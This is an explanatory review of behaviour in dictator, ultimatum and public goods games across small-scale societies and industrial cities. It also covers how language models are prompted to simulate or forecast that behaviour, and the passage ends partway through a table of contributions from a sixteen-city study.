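# Language model predictions of behavior in economic games compared with cross-cultural field data

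## What are the games, and what can a language model be asked to do with them?

Economic games are short decision tasks in which each player's earnings depend on other people's choices as well as their own. Economists and psychologists use them to measure how people treat one another when money is at stake. Since the 1990s, researchers have taken the ultimatum, dictator and public goods games to cities, farming villages and foraging camps around the world and found that people in different societies play them differently. More recently, researchers have given the same games to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the answers with what people in those places did.

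Players usually keep what they earn. This matters, Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) explain in *Economic Games*, a guide for researchers, because players may still want to look generous but have to give up money to do so, whereas anyone can claim to be generous in a questionnaire for free.

### Dividing a sum

In the dictator game, one player decides alone how much of a sum to give to another. If the dictator receives $100 and gives $20, the dictator keeps $80 and the recipient gets $20. A player who cares only about money gives nothing. Because the recipient has no move, the gift measures willingness to give without any worry about how the other person will react. Thielmann and colleagues report that dictators give about 30% on average across published experiments. Roughly a third keep everything, another third give something, but less than half, and the rest give half or more. Dictators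 give much less when they first have to work for the money.

The ultimatum game adds a response from the second player. One player, the proposer, proposes a split of the $100, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the proposer offers $20 and the responder accepts, they earn $80 and $20. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. We can find what purely selfish players would do by working backwards from the responder's decision. A responder who cares only about money prefers $1 to nothing and accepts any offer above zero. A proposer who foresees this offers $1, or nothing if the responder would accept even that.

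People rarely play this way. In the figures Thielmann and colleagues collect, proposers offer about 40% on average, and the most common offer is close to an even split. Responders hardly ever reject offers of 40% or more and almost always reject offers below 10%. An offer of $40 may therefore come from a sense of fairness or from fear of rejection, and the ultimatum game alone cannot separate the two. Experimenters often run the dictator game alongside it because recipients in that game cannot reject the offer, so fear of rejection cannot explain what people still give.

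Rejections are ambiguous too. A responder who turns down $20 gives up that money to take $80 away from the proposer, and may do so to make their outcomes equal or out of spite. In *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games*, Camerer and Fehr use "self-interested" only for people who do not care about the outcomes of others, and "social preferences" for how people rank divisions of money between themselves and others. Game theory requires only that players act consistently on their preferences, so a rejection need not be a mistake. The predictions of selfish play also assume that players care only about their own money.

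Low offers are rare, so experimenters have little evidence about who would refuse them. The strategy method addresses this by having the responder answer every possible offer in advance (yes or no to $0, $10, $20 and so on up to $100). The experimenter then applies the relevant answer to the offer the proposer actually made. Many studies ask only for the smallest acceptable offer, which cannot show whether a player would also refuse offers for being too high. The method's drawback is that most of the answers concern offers that are never made, and responders accept more readily when they face a single actual offer.

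### Paying into a pot

In the public goods game each member of a group chooses how much to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all members, whatever each of them paid in. A player who starts with an endowment *e* and contributes *g* earns

*e* − *g* + (*m* × *G*) / *N*

where *G* is the total the group pays in, *m* the multiplier and *N* the number of players. The multiplier has to lie above 1 and below *N*. Above 1, every dollar in the pot makes the group richer. Below *N*, the person who put the dollar in gets back less than a dollar.

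Take four players with $20 each and a multiplier of 2. They contribute $20, $10, $10 and $0. The pot of $40 becomes $80, everyone receives $20 from it, and the players finish with $20, $30, $30 and $40. The one who paid in nothing earns the most. The same thing happens whatever the others do:

| | You pay in $20 | You keep $20 |
|---|---|---|
| The other three each pay in $20 | You earn $40 | You earn $50 |
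| The other three pay in nothing | You earn $10 | You earn $20 |

Keeping the money earns you $10 more in either row, but costs each of the other three players $10. If all four keep it, they finish with $20 each, when full contributions would have given them $40. A player who cares only about money contributes nothing, so researchers read contributions as a measure of cooperation. But contributions also reflect players' beliefs about each other, since someone willing to cooperate may contribute nothing because they expect the others to do the same.

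Many experiments add a punishment stage, in which players see what each of them contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. If every $1 spent takes $3 from the target, the player who contributed $20 in the round above could spend $2 to punish the one who contributed nothing, leaving them with $18 and $34. A selfish player never punishes in a single round, because it costs money and earns none. Selfish players who foresee that no one will punish therefore still contribute nothing. Players can punish anyone, so the player who contributed $10 could also pay to reduce the earnings of the one who contributed $20. Punishing someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more is called antisocial punishment, and its frequency varies across societies.

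### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word in a text is (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). It generates text by adding a word and repeating the calculation. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) describes two phases of training. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. That text includes people haggling, complaining about prices and explaining what they think is fair, as well as most published research on these games. The second phase turns the text predictor into a helpful assistant. Human raters score the model's responses, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its responses score higher. The model's answer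 in a dictator game therefore depends on what people write and what raters liked, neither of which is a record of what people do with $100.

A language model can give different answers to the same question because the software picks each word at random, using the probabilities the model has calculated. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the software always picks the most likely word, and higher values give less likely words a better chance. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that even with every setting fixed, small numerical differences between computer chips can change the output.

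A model can give the same answer every time even when its sampling settings allow variation. In tests that Wang and colleagues published in July 2025, GPT-4o gave away $50 in all 100 runs of a $100 dictator game, at its default temperature of 1. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) identifies two main themes in the earlier literature, one of which is that models become more deterministic as they become more capable.

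When a model's answers do vary, it isn't obvious what the variation represents. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) distinguishes between treating the answers as those of one subject who wavers and treating each answer as a random draw from a population. Under the second interpretation, a model that gives exactly half in all of a hundred runs represents a village where everyone gives exactly half.

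### Three requests

Researchers put three different requests to a model, and studies often blur them. The simplest is to ask for the model's own choice:

> You have $100 to divide between yourself and a stranger. The stranger has no say and will never learn who you are. How much do you give? Answer with one number.

When a model is asked for its own choice in a game, the answer depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. There is no correct human answer to match, though people often compare the model's choice with the human average, from which it often differs. Asking for the model's own choice is also harder than it looks, because even a baseline prompt can assign a role. In their games, Wang and colleagues used a baseline prompt that described the model as a helpful assistant. In their companion experiment on budget decisions, they used a baseline that instructed it to act as "a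 human decision maker".

Role-play makes the part explicit. The researcher writes a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described person:

> You are a 45-year-old woman who grows maize in a village in western Kenya. A visiting researcher gives you a day's wage and asks how much of it you want to give to another person from your village, who will not learn your name. How much do you give? Answer as this woman, with one percentage.

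Here the model makes one person's choice, and no single answer is wrong, because real farmers differ. The comparison with field data only becomes meaningful after many runs, preferably with many personas. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) used many personas in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. They varied the title and surname of a simulated participant, described an ultimatum offer, and had the model complete the record of whether that participant accepted. Because there were only two possible answers, they could read the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" directly from the model instead of sampling. Persona wording can also be ambiguous. One of Wang and colleagues' personas reads "You are a helpful elderly assistant", which could describe an old person or an old chatbot.

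A forecast drops the acting and asks about the population:

> Researchers asked 100 adults in a maize-growing village in western Kenya to divide a day's wage with an anonymous person from the same village. Estimate the average share they gave. Then estimate what percentage gave nothing, less than half, exactly half, and more than half.

This answer can be compared directly with the measured distribution. It also requires a different ability from role-playing. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a study of games in which good play means randomizing, distinguishes choosing the right probabilities from producing choices that follow them. Similarly, a model might correctly forecast that a third of dictators give nothing, yet hand over half in every role-play. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioral science tasks for models, also lists simulating play and predicting it as separate tasks.

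Confusing the requests can make a result look much better than it is. One popular test of human likeness draws one answer from the model and one from the human data, then checks which is more common among humans. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* notes that a model does best on this test by always giving the most common human answer. GPT-4o passed the test in every game Wang and colleagues tried, including the dictator game, where its answer was always $50. This is decent evidence that the model makes an ordinary choice, but no evidence that it can reproduce how choices vary across a population.

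### The simulated subject

Much of this work goes back to a proposal that the economist John Horton first circulated in 2023 and has since expanded with Filippas and Manning. Economists have long reasoned about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person whom they give preferences and information and then place in a situation to see what follows. Horton and colleagues propose treating a language model the same way, as a simulated experimental subject that helps researchers learn about people. They call it *Homo silicus*. They say that results still need to be confirmed with human data, and they see the model mainly as a cheap way to try out designs and look for effects worth testing on real subjects.

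Their own dictator experiment shows how much a model's choices depend on the prompt. They took six choices between two fixed divisions of money from a 2002 study and gave each one to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 100 times. In results published in February 2026, the models without a persona chose quite differently from the human subjects, even though the original study was almost certainly in their training text. Llama tended to choose selfishly, while the others tended to choose the division with the larger total. When the researchers added one-line personas such as "You only care about fairness between players", the models followed them with few exceptions.

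This is useful, but a model that follows a one-line persona so closely will also follow an inaccurate one. Horton and colleagues addressed this by fitting the mix of personas to human data. For GPT-4o, the mixture that best matched the human choices was 53% self-interested players, 37% players who maximize the total payoff, and 10% players who care about equality. When they applied such mixtures to a new set of two-stage games, the average squared error across the four models was 0.094, compared with 0.182 without personas. This improvement depended on having human choices from a closely related game to fit the mixtures to.

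It is much less certain that this carries over to other societies. Critics object that the people who write public text are an unusual group, and Horton and colleagues answer that economists' questions usually don't depend much on who is in the sample. Nobody thinks demand curves slope downward only in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) populations, the ones psychologists study most. That reply is fair for prices but weak for these games, because what people offer and refuse changes from one society to the next. Horton and colleagues also expect simulations to work best where digital text covers the subject well, and foragers and herders have written very little of it.

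## What did the games show in small-scale societies?

Until the mid-1990s, the ultimatum game gave much the same result wherever researchers ran it. Students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Tokyo and Yogyakarta offered between 40% and 50% of the money on average and often rejected low offers. Many economists concluded that humans have an innate sense of fairness, an innate taste for punishing unfairness, or both. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon and got a very different result.

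### The Machiguenga and Los Angeles

The Machiguenga are a small-scale society, meaning a community of foragers, herders or small farmers who deal mostly with people they know. They hunt, fish and gather, and they grow manioc. Each family produces most of what it needs, and people rarely cooperate outside the family.

Henrich (2000), in *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?*, set the stake at 20 soles, about 2.3 days' pay from the logging and oil companies that sometimes hired local people. Henrich explained the rules in Spanish to an initial group of 12 men, and a bilingual schoolteacher repeated them in Machiguenga. Another 30 players were drawn at random. Before playing, everyone had to answer at least two practice questions correctly in private, and Henrich turned away several people who still could not after half an hour. Players knew only that their partner came from their own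 village, which had about 70 adults.

Because the setting was so unusual, Henrich repeated the game with 15 pairs of anthropology graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Their department also had about 70 adults, and the $160 stake was again worth about 2.3 days' pay. The instructions were the same, and in both places the players knew Henrich and could expect to deal with him again.

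Machiguenga proposers offered 26% on average, compared with 48% for the graduate students in Los Angeles, even though the Machiguenga villagers all knew one another. The most common Machiguenga offer was 15%, or 3 soles. Ten of the 21 offers were below 20%, and responders rejected only one of those. Nobody in Los Angeles offered less than 20% or rejected an offer, so the game did not directly show how the students would respond to such low offers, but they told Henrich that they would usually refuse anything under 25%.

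The interviews help explain the difference. Several Machiguenga responders said they would accept any amount of money, however much the proposer kept. They seemed to think it was bad luck to be the responder. The few proposers who offered half said this was fair, and were certain that others in the village would have accepted less. These proposers had all had more contact than their neighbors with Westerners, especially North American missionaries.

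### Fifteen societies

A result from one village could be a fluke, so twelve field researchers, most of them anthropologists, ran the games in 15 small-scale societies across 12 countries. Three of the societies were foragers, six practiced slash-and-burn gardening, four herded animals and two farmed on a small scale. *Overview and Synthesis* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2004) brings the results together. Players were anonymous to one another, the stake was worth at least a day's wages, and in most places the researchers tested whether people understood the game before letting them play. Every site ran the ultimatum game, several ran a public goods game, and three ran the dictator game.

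The table shows results for 11 of the groups, with typical student results at the bottom. Where two offers are listed as most common, the more popular one comes first.

| Group | Mean ultimatum offer | Most common offers | Offers rejected | Offers of 20% or less rejected | Mean dictator gift | Mean public goods contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 57% | 50% | 4 of 20, invented | 3 of 8, invented | – | – |
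| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 50% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 | – | 65% |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 50% | 2 of 56 | none made | 31% | 58% |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 | – | – |
| Achuar (Ecuador) | 43% | 50% | 2 of 15 | 1 of 3 | – | – |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 | – | – |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 37% | 50%, 30% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 | 32% | 54% |
| Mapuche (Chile) | 34% | 50%, 33% | 2 of 31 | 2 of 12 | – | 34% |
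| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 20%, 50% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 | 20% | – |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 15%, 25% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 | – | 22% |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| University students | 42–48% | 50% | – | about half | 20–30% | 40–60% |

In Lamalera the researcher wanted to see some low offers refused, so he showed responders invented offers of 10% to 50% instead of the real ones. The figure for the most common Aché offer comes from the project's first summary, *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001). The 2004 table gives 40%, which contradicts the text of the same chapter. That text also gives an average Aché contribution in the public goods game of between 40% and 60%, while the table gives 65%.

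Average offers ranged from 25% to 57% across societies, a much wider range than among students. Rejection rates varied even more. Nearly half of Tsimané offers were 30% or less, and responders accepted all of them. Hadza responders rejected almost a quarter of all offers.

In the dictator game, students most often give nothing. Every Tsimané player gave something, most often a quarter of the money, and the most common gift among the Orma was half. The Hadza most often gave 10%, though gifts of nothing and of half were also popular. Students are a poor baseline, because other adults in industrialized societies give 40% to 50% on average, as Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) note in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*. All three groups were less generous than those adults.

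The public goods results differ in distribution as well as in average. Students tend to contribute either nothing or everything. Among the Machiguenga, 38% contributed nothing and no one contributed everything, while most Aché and Tsimané players chose something in between. The averages are only roughly comparable, because each dollar paid in returned 37.5 cents to a Machiguenga contributor but 50 cents to a Tsimané or Orma one, and people contribute more when the return is higher. The Mapuche of Chile and their non-Mapuche neighbors, the Huinca, are easier to compare because they played with the same return and group size. The Mapuche contributed 34% and the Huinca 58%, although the two groups have lived side by side and intermarried for about a century.

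No group behaved as the selfish model predicts. High offers alone don't show this, since a selfish proposer who fears rejection may offer a lot. The researchers therefore used the rejections in each society to estimate the offer that would earn a proposer the most on average. Achuar proposers offered four times that amount. Only the Hadza and the Sangu farmers (a Tanzanian group) offered roughly what would have earned them the most, and responders in both groups turned down money, which selfish responders would not do.

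It seems unlikely that proposers were selfish and gave up some money only to be sure of a deal. Henrich and colleagues calculated that, for this to be true of the Shona of Zimbabwe, one of the milder cases, a player would have to be so cautious as to value an even chance of winning $9 at only 4 cents. When researchers offered actual gambles to the Mapuche and the Sangu, both groups preferred risk.

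### How the fieldworkers explained the results

Many proposers among the Au and the Gnau, two neighboring groups, offered more than half, though the average offers were unremarkable. Responders rejected these high offers about as often as low ones. Henrich and colleagues connect this with gift-giving in Melanesia, where accepting a gift, even an unrequested one, creates a debt. The giver can ask for something in return at an awkward time or in an awkward form, such as political support, and a person with outstanding debts loses status. People often refuse very large gifts for this reason, and the responders may have treated large offers the same way.

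In Lamalera, almost two-thirds of proposers offered exactly half of the stake, and most of the others offered more. The stake was ten days' wages' worth of cigarettes rather than money, which would have looked like gambling. When a crew there brings in a whale, a designated person divides it into fixed shares for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others. Proposers may have felt that they were dividing a catch, which would help explain their offers.

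Groups that live by foraging can play very differently. The Aché, who were full-time foragers until a few decades before the study, share meat so thoroughly that hunters often leave their kill outside camp for others to find, to avoid seeming boastful. Aché proposers made generous offers, and responders rejected none. The Hadza also share meat widely, but grudgingly, because they fear gossip and exclusion if they don't. Some hunters wait at the edge of camp until dark so they can sneak meat into their shelters. Hadza proposers made low offers, and responders often rejected them.

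These accounts are plausible, but the researchers wrote them after seeing the results, and an expert on a society can probably find a custom to match almost any pattern of play. The evidence from the Orma is better. Orma players recognized the public goods game as a *harambee*, a collection that a community holds to pay for a road or a school, and began calling it "the harambee game". Rich households are supposed to give more to a real harambee, and wealthier Orma also contributed more in the public goods game, but their wealth made no difference to their offers in the ultimatum game.

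This suggests that people ask what familiar situation the game resembles and then follow the rule for that situation. Another explanation is that some societies make people more fair-minded in general. Henrich and colleagues say that most of their data cannot separate the two explanations. If the first is right, a society's behavior in one game is a poor predictor of its behavior in another.

### Markets and cooperation

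The team also looked for something that could explain the differences across all the societies at once. They ranked the societies on two characteristics:

- **Payoffs to cooperation**: how much people gain by working with others outside the family. The Machiguenga and Tsimané rank lowest and the whalers of Lamalera highest.
- **Market integration**: how far people live by buying and selling. The Hadza rank lowest, because their lives would hardly change if markets disappeared. The Orma, who trade livestock and work for wages, rank highest.

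To produce the rankings, the researchers stood in a line and compared their society with those of their neighbors, swapping places until nobody wanted to move. They then averaged the market ranking with rankings of settlement size and political complexity, because the three were so closely related. The resulting equation for a group's average ultimatum offer, as a share of the stake, is

average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × *C* + 0.012 × *M*

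where *C* is the rank for payoffs to cooperation and *M* the combined market index. Lamalera ranks seventh on cooperation and the Machiguenga first, so the equation predicts that this difference alone raises the average offer by 6 × 0.021, or about 13 percentage points. The actual gap between the two groups is 31 points.

Together the two measures account for 47% of the variation in average offers between groups. The figure was 68% in the 2001 summary, which used only the market ranking and slightly different averages for some groups. With fewer than 20 data points, neither percentage is precise, but the direction of the result is more reliable. In the 2005 version, Henrich and colleagues swapped each pair of neighboring ranks in turn to test whether small ranking mistakes could have produced the result, and both relationships held after every swap.

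### Why sex and wealth explained little

The 47% describes differences between group averages. Group membership accounts for only about 12% of the variation between individual offers, so most of the variation lies within groups. Once Henrich and colleagues took group membership into account, the proposer's sex, age, schooling and relative wealth did not predict offers. Wealth mattered in only one of 12 data sets from individual societies, the Orma public goods game.

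The researchers conclude only that the characteristics they measured do not predict play consistently. One possible reason is that few characteristics mean the same thing everywhere. For example, the team measured wealth in livestock in some places and in land planted with cash crops in others. A characteristic may also have opposite effects in different societies, which cancel out when researchers pool the data. And some of the variation may be noise from players who misunderstood the game.

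Within a society, a player's village or camp sometimes predicted behavior better than personal characteristics did. Among the Tsimané, village was the best predictor of both ultimatum offers and public goods contributions. Among the Hadza, the best predictor was camp size. Ultimatum offers averaged 40% in the largest camp and 27% in the smaller ones, even though people often move between camps. A single average for the Hadza therefore combines camps with quite different offers.

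### Who pays to punish

The first round left little evidence on rejection in societies where low offers were rare. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) describes a second round, in which 1,762 adults in 15 populations played under more uniform rules. The stake was always one day's wage. Responders used the strategy method, deciding in advance whether to accept each possible offer, from nothing to the whole stake. The populations, some of them new, ranged from Hadza foragers to wage workers in Accra, Ghana, and adults in Missouri.

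The researchers added a third-party punishment game, in which an observer can pay to punish the player who divides the money. Suppose the first player gives the second player $10 of $100 and keeps $90. A third player has $50 and may spend $10 of it to take $30 from the first player. If the third player does so, the three finish with $60, $10 and $40. Unlike a responder who rejects a low offer, the third player has no personal grievance.

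In every population, people punished more often as the split became less equal. The amount of punishment differed enormously:

- **Refusing a low offer**: Overall, 56.5% of responders rejected an offer of 10% in the ultimatum game. In five populations, including the Tsimané, fewer than 15% did. In four others more than 60% did.
- **Punishing for someone else**: Two-thirds of third parties paid to punish a player who gave nothing. The share was about 28% among the Tsimané and the Hadza and over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli, two farming peoples in Kenya.

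The Hadza readily reject low offers made to themselves, but few will pay to punish a stranger for being stingy to someone else, so the two behaviors have to be measured separately.

Group membership explained 34% of the variation in the lowest ultimatum offer that people would accept, a good deal more than it had explained for offers in the first round. Adding sex, age, education, household size, income and wealth raised the share explained to 41.5%. Without group membership, these personal characteristics explained about 16%, so they had some influence on refusals but could not replace knowledge of the society.

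The second round also showed that the Au and Gnau were not alone in refusing offers above half. In six of the 14 nonstudent populations, people became more likely to refuse offers as they rose above half, and in two populations about half or more of the responders would refuse the entire stake. Other researchers have found the same pattern in Russia and China, so Melanesian ideas about gifts cannot be the whole explanation. The Au, Hadza and Tsimané played in much the same way in both rounds, which makes it less likely that their unusual results were accidents.

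Populations that punished more also gave more in the dictator game, where nobody can punish. Where third parties demanded 10 percentage points more for the second player, dictators gave about 2 to 3 points more. The researchers expected this from theories in which punishment keeps norms of fairness stable over generations. Yasawa Island in Fiji is one exception. In their chapter *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich found that most people there would accept an offer of zero.

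### Markets, religion and community size

*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich and colleagues, 2010) re-examined the market result with a better measure. The researchers estimated what share of its calories a household bought, rather than ranking societies by discussion. They also recorded whether players followed a world religion (Christianity or Islam) and how many people lived in their community.

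Offers were higher where people bought more of their food, by about 2 to 3 points for each extra 20 percentage points of food bought. Followers of a world religion also offered more, but not in every game. The statistical model predicts that a community that buys all its food and follows a world religion offers roughly 20 points more in the dictator and ultimatum games than one that buys no food and follows a local religion. The predicted difference in the third-party game is about half that. Community size was related to punishment rather than offers, with larger communities punishing more.

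Family ties and returned favors support cooperation only among people who know each other. Large societies also need people to treat strangers fairly, and the proposed explanation is that markets and world religions spread the norms that make them do so. A bad reputation is much of the punishment for cheating in a small village, but people in a town deal with strangers whose reputation they don't know, so somebody has to be willing to punish cheats.

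Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues (2008), in *More ‘altruistic’ punishment in larger societies*, had already examined community size in 12 of these populations. On average, third parties among the Hadza, who live in camps of about 33 people, stopped punishing once a gift reached 6% of the stake. Among the Gusii, who live in towns of about 3,600, the figure was 41%. The correlation between the rank of a community's size and the gift its third parties required was about 0.7. But the figure for Accra, a city of two million, was 26%, lower than for the Au, whose villages have about 240 people. Marlowe and colleagues suggest that the Au and the Shuar of Ecuador punish so much for the size of their communities because both were at war until recently, and groups that can make everyone fight do better in war. They based this explanation on remarks from the researchers who worked there and did not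 test it.

### Rival readings of the market result

In the first round, market integration had a correlation of 0.93 with how often people deal anonymously with others, 0.91 with political complexity and 0.73 with settlement size. Markets or any of these could have raised offers, and their effects were almost impossible to separate, so the results don't establish that trade teaches people to deal fairly with strangers. The 2010 study separates community size and religion from markets statistically, but it too compares only 15 populations, and these influences can arrive together, as missionaries and markets did among the Machiguenga.

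People who traded more mostly did not offer more than their neighbors, although they should have if trading itself changes people. In the first round, Orma who had worked for wages made higher ultimatum offers, but wage workers in the other societies where researchers checked did not. Tsimané who lived close to the market town of San Borja played no differently from those in remote villages. For *Market integration, reciprocity and fairness in rural papua new guinea*, Tracer chose the Au and Gnau villages in 1998 to test whether money and markets change play, and people in both villages played in the same unusual way. A defender of the market explanation can reply that norms belong to whole communities, so a person picks them up from neighbors without trading much. This is reasonable, but it makes that explanation harder to test.

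Communities that already treat strangers fairly may also find it easier to trade, so fairness could lead to trade instead of resulting from it. Henrich and colleagues assumed that the features they ranked were not results of the behavior in the games, and they admit that this could be false. They tried to reduce the problem in the cooperation ranking by asking how much a group could gain from cooperating where it lives, instead of how much it actually cooperates. They had no similar adjustment for markets.

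Another possibility is that people with little experience of strangers don't really believe that a game is anonymous and played only once, so they act as if someone will find out. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, quoted in The Psychologist on the 2006 study, warned against reading too much into such games because anonymous punishment would have been rare or absent in the small groups of our ancestors. If players were worried about being found out, people in small-scale societies should have been the most generous, since they have the most reason to worry about their reputation, but about half of the 15 societies in the first round offered less than students did.

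Henrich has since argued that the games measure norms for brief cash dealings with strangers, not generosity to family or loyalty to friends. In his view, people in small-scale societies who make low offers are favoring their relatives and friends over a stranger. A Machiguenga man who keeps 85% of the stake may therefore be no less generous than a student who offers half, because he may be keeping the money for people close to him.

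## How do cities and nations differ?

Most comparisons between industrial countries use students, who are about the same age and have had a similar education in each city. This makes it easier to attribute any remaining difference to the country. These differences are mostly smaller than the one between the Machiguenga and Los Angeles, and their size depends heavily on the game.

### Bargaining in four cities

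*Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) set the pattern for later work. The researchers ran the ultimatum game in all four cities, but a poor translation, an unfamiliar currency or the experimenter's manner could also make results differ between cities. To check for this, they also ran a market game in which several buyers bid for an object from a single seller. Game theory predicts that competition will push the price up until the seller gets almost all the gains. This happened in every city, so the procedure probably did not cause any differences between cities in the ultimatum game.

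In the ultimatum game, players in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana offered more than players in Tokyo, who offered more than players in Jerusalem. Responders in the cities with lower offers did not reject more often. Proposers and responders in each city therefore seem to have shared an idea of what a reasonable offer was, and that idea differed between cities.

Later results made it less clear that this was a difference between nations. Roth and colleagues found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, but in 1999 Buchan, Croson and Johnson found the reverse among students in Pennsylvania and Tokyo. That year Okada and Riedl found no difference between Vienna and Kyoto. Most of these studies tested one city per country, so nobody knew whether Pittsburgh differed more from Jerusalem than from New York.

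### Seventy-five ultimatum results

One way around the problem is to combine many experiments. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. The average offer was 40.4% of the money, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Rejection rates varied far more across results than offers did.

The table gives the averages for industrial countries with at least two results.

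| Country | Results | Mean offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, east | 22 | 40.5% | 17.2% |
| United States, west | 6 | 42.6% | 9.4% |
| Israel | 5 | 41.7% | 17.7% |
| Japan | 3 | 44.7% | 19.3% |
| France | 3 | 40.2% | 30.8% |
| Slovakia | 3 | 43.2% | 12.7% |
| Netherlands | 2 | 42.3% | 9.2% |
| Romania | 2 | 37.0% | 23.5% |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 34.3% | 23.4% |

Most countries had too few results to analyze separately, so Oosterbeek and colleagues grouped them into regions and adjusted for differences in experimental design. Offers did not differ significantly between regions, but rejection rates did. Compared with the eastern United States, the rejection rate for offers of the same size was about 13 percentage points higher in Asia and 7 points lower in the western United States. The difference within the United States was better established, since the Asian result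 was significant only at the 10% level.

The category "Asia" is also unclear, because it combines Japan and Indonesia with Mongolia, where responders rejected 5% of offers, and Papua New Guinea, where they rejected 33.5%. The two Papua New Guinea results come from the Au and the Gnau, whose responders rejected high offers as well as low ones. South America is just as mixed, since it includes the Machiguenga, who offered 26%, and the Aché, who offered about half. Regional averages hide the large differences between small-scale societies, so the lack of regional differences in offers does not contradict them.

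Study design mattered about as much as region. The strategy method raised the rejection rate by about 13 points. First-time players offered about 3 points more than experienced players. Larger stakes made responders less likely to reject offers and lowered offers slightly, by less than 6 points between the smallest and largest stakes in the data. Someone who compares a Japanese study using one method with an American study using another could easily mistake an effect of the method for an effect of culture.

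### Cultural scores

Oosterbeek and colleagues then tested whether two cultural traits might explain the differences, using scores from Geert Hofstede's survey of IBM employees in 50 countries. *Individualism* is high where people expect to look after only themselves and their immediate family. *Power distance* is high where less powerful people expect and accept an unequal distribution of power. Oosterbeek and colleagues predicted lower offers in individualist countries and fewer rejections in countries with high power distance. Neither score had a significant effect on offers or rejections.

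Respect for authority, a measure that the political scientist Ronald Inglehart derived from the World Values Survey, was a slightly better predictor. Offers were about 1.6 points lower for each extra point on this scale, which ran from −1.58 in Japan to 1.75 in Peru, but rejections were not significantly related to it. National levels of trust, attitudes to competition, income per head and income inequality predicted neither offers nor rejections.

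These tests are weak, partly because they apply national scores to people the scores don't describe. The Machiguenga are the only Peruvian entry, so the analysis assigns them the power distance score of IBM's employees in Peru. Peru also has the highest score for respect for authority and the lowest average offer of any country in the data, and that offer comes from the Machiguenga.

The reasoning behind the predictions was also weak. Chai, Dorj and Sherstyuk (2018), in *Cultural values and behavior in dictator, ultimatum and trust games*, point out that people who accept hierarchy have a reason to accept a low offer only if they think the proposer ranks above them, and players in these experiments know nothing about each other's rank. Traditional religious values, which Inglehart's measure partly reflects, could make people more generous instead of less. Chai and colleagues measured individual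 players' attitudes with questions from the World Values Survey and derived their own predictions from an anthropological theory about group loyalty and social rules. Most of these predictions held, though more clearly in some games than in others.

Individualism may still matter in other games. Marini and Ulivieri (2024), in *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology*, found that a country's individualism predicted outcomes in a set of games that included the dictator game, after controlling for economic development and cultural diversity. But the ultimatum game results give little reason to think that a country's Hofstede scores predict how its people will bargain.

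### Giving

Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, the standard summary of the dictator game, covers 616 experimental treatments. Dictators gave away 28% of the money on average, 17% of them gave exactly half, and 5% gave everything. Much of the data comes from Western students, who are a poor baseline for other adults.

Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis in 2014. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalog of replications, they found it robust with one important exception, which concerns versions of the game where the dictator can also take money from the recipient. Engel reported that this option had no significant effect on giving, but Zhang and Ortmann found a substantial effect.

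Experiments also differ in who plays the dictator. In the standard version, half of the players are dictators and the rest only receive. In other versions, everyone gives and receives at once, or everyone decides how much to give but only half of the decisions count. Engel did not control for this. Grech, Nax and Soos, in *Incentivization matters*, later identified which version each study used and corrected some of the averages and standard errors in Engel's data. Two countries can therefore appear to differ in generosity because their researchers chose different versions of the game.

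### Cooperation in sixteen cities

Combining studies with different designs makes it hard to isolate the effect of the country. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, avoided this problem by running the same public goods experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. The students were similar in age, mostly middle class or above, and usually strangers to one another.

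Each player belonged to a group of four and received 20 tokens per round. Each token put in the common pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. The same four people played ten rounds on computers, without learning who the others were.

They also played ten rounds with a punishment stage, in which each player could assign up to ten deduction points to each of the other members. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three. Players did not learn who had punished them.

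The table shows average contributions over the ten rounds, out of 20 tokens.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
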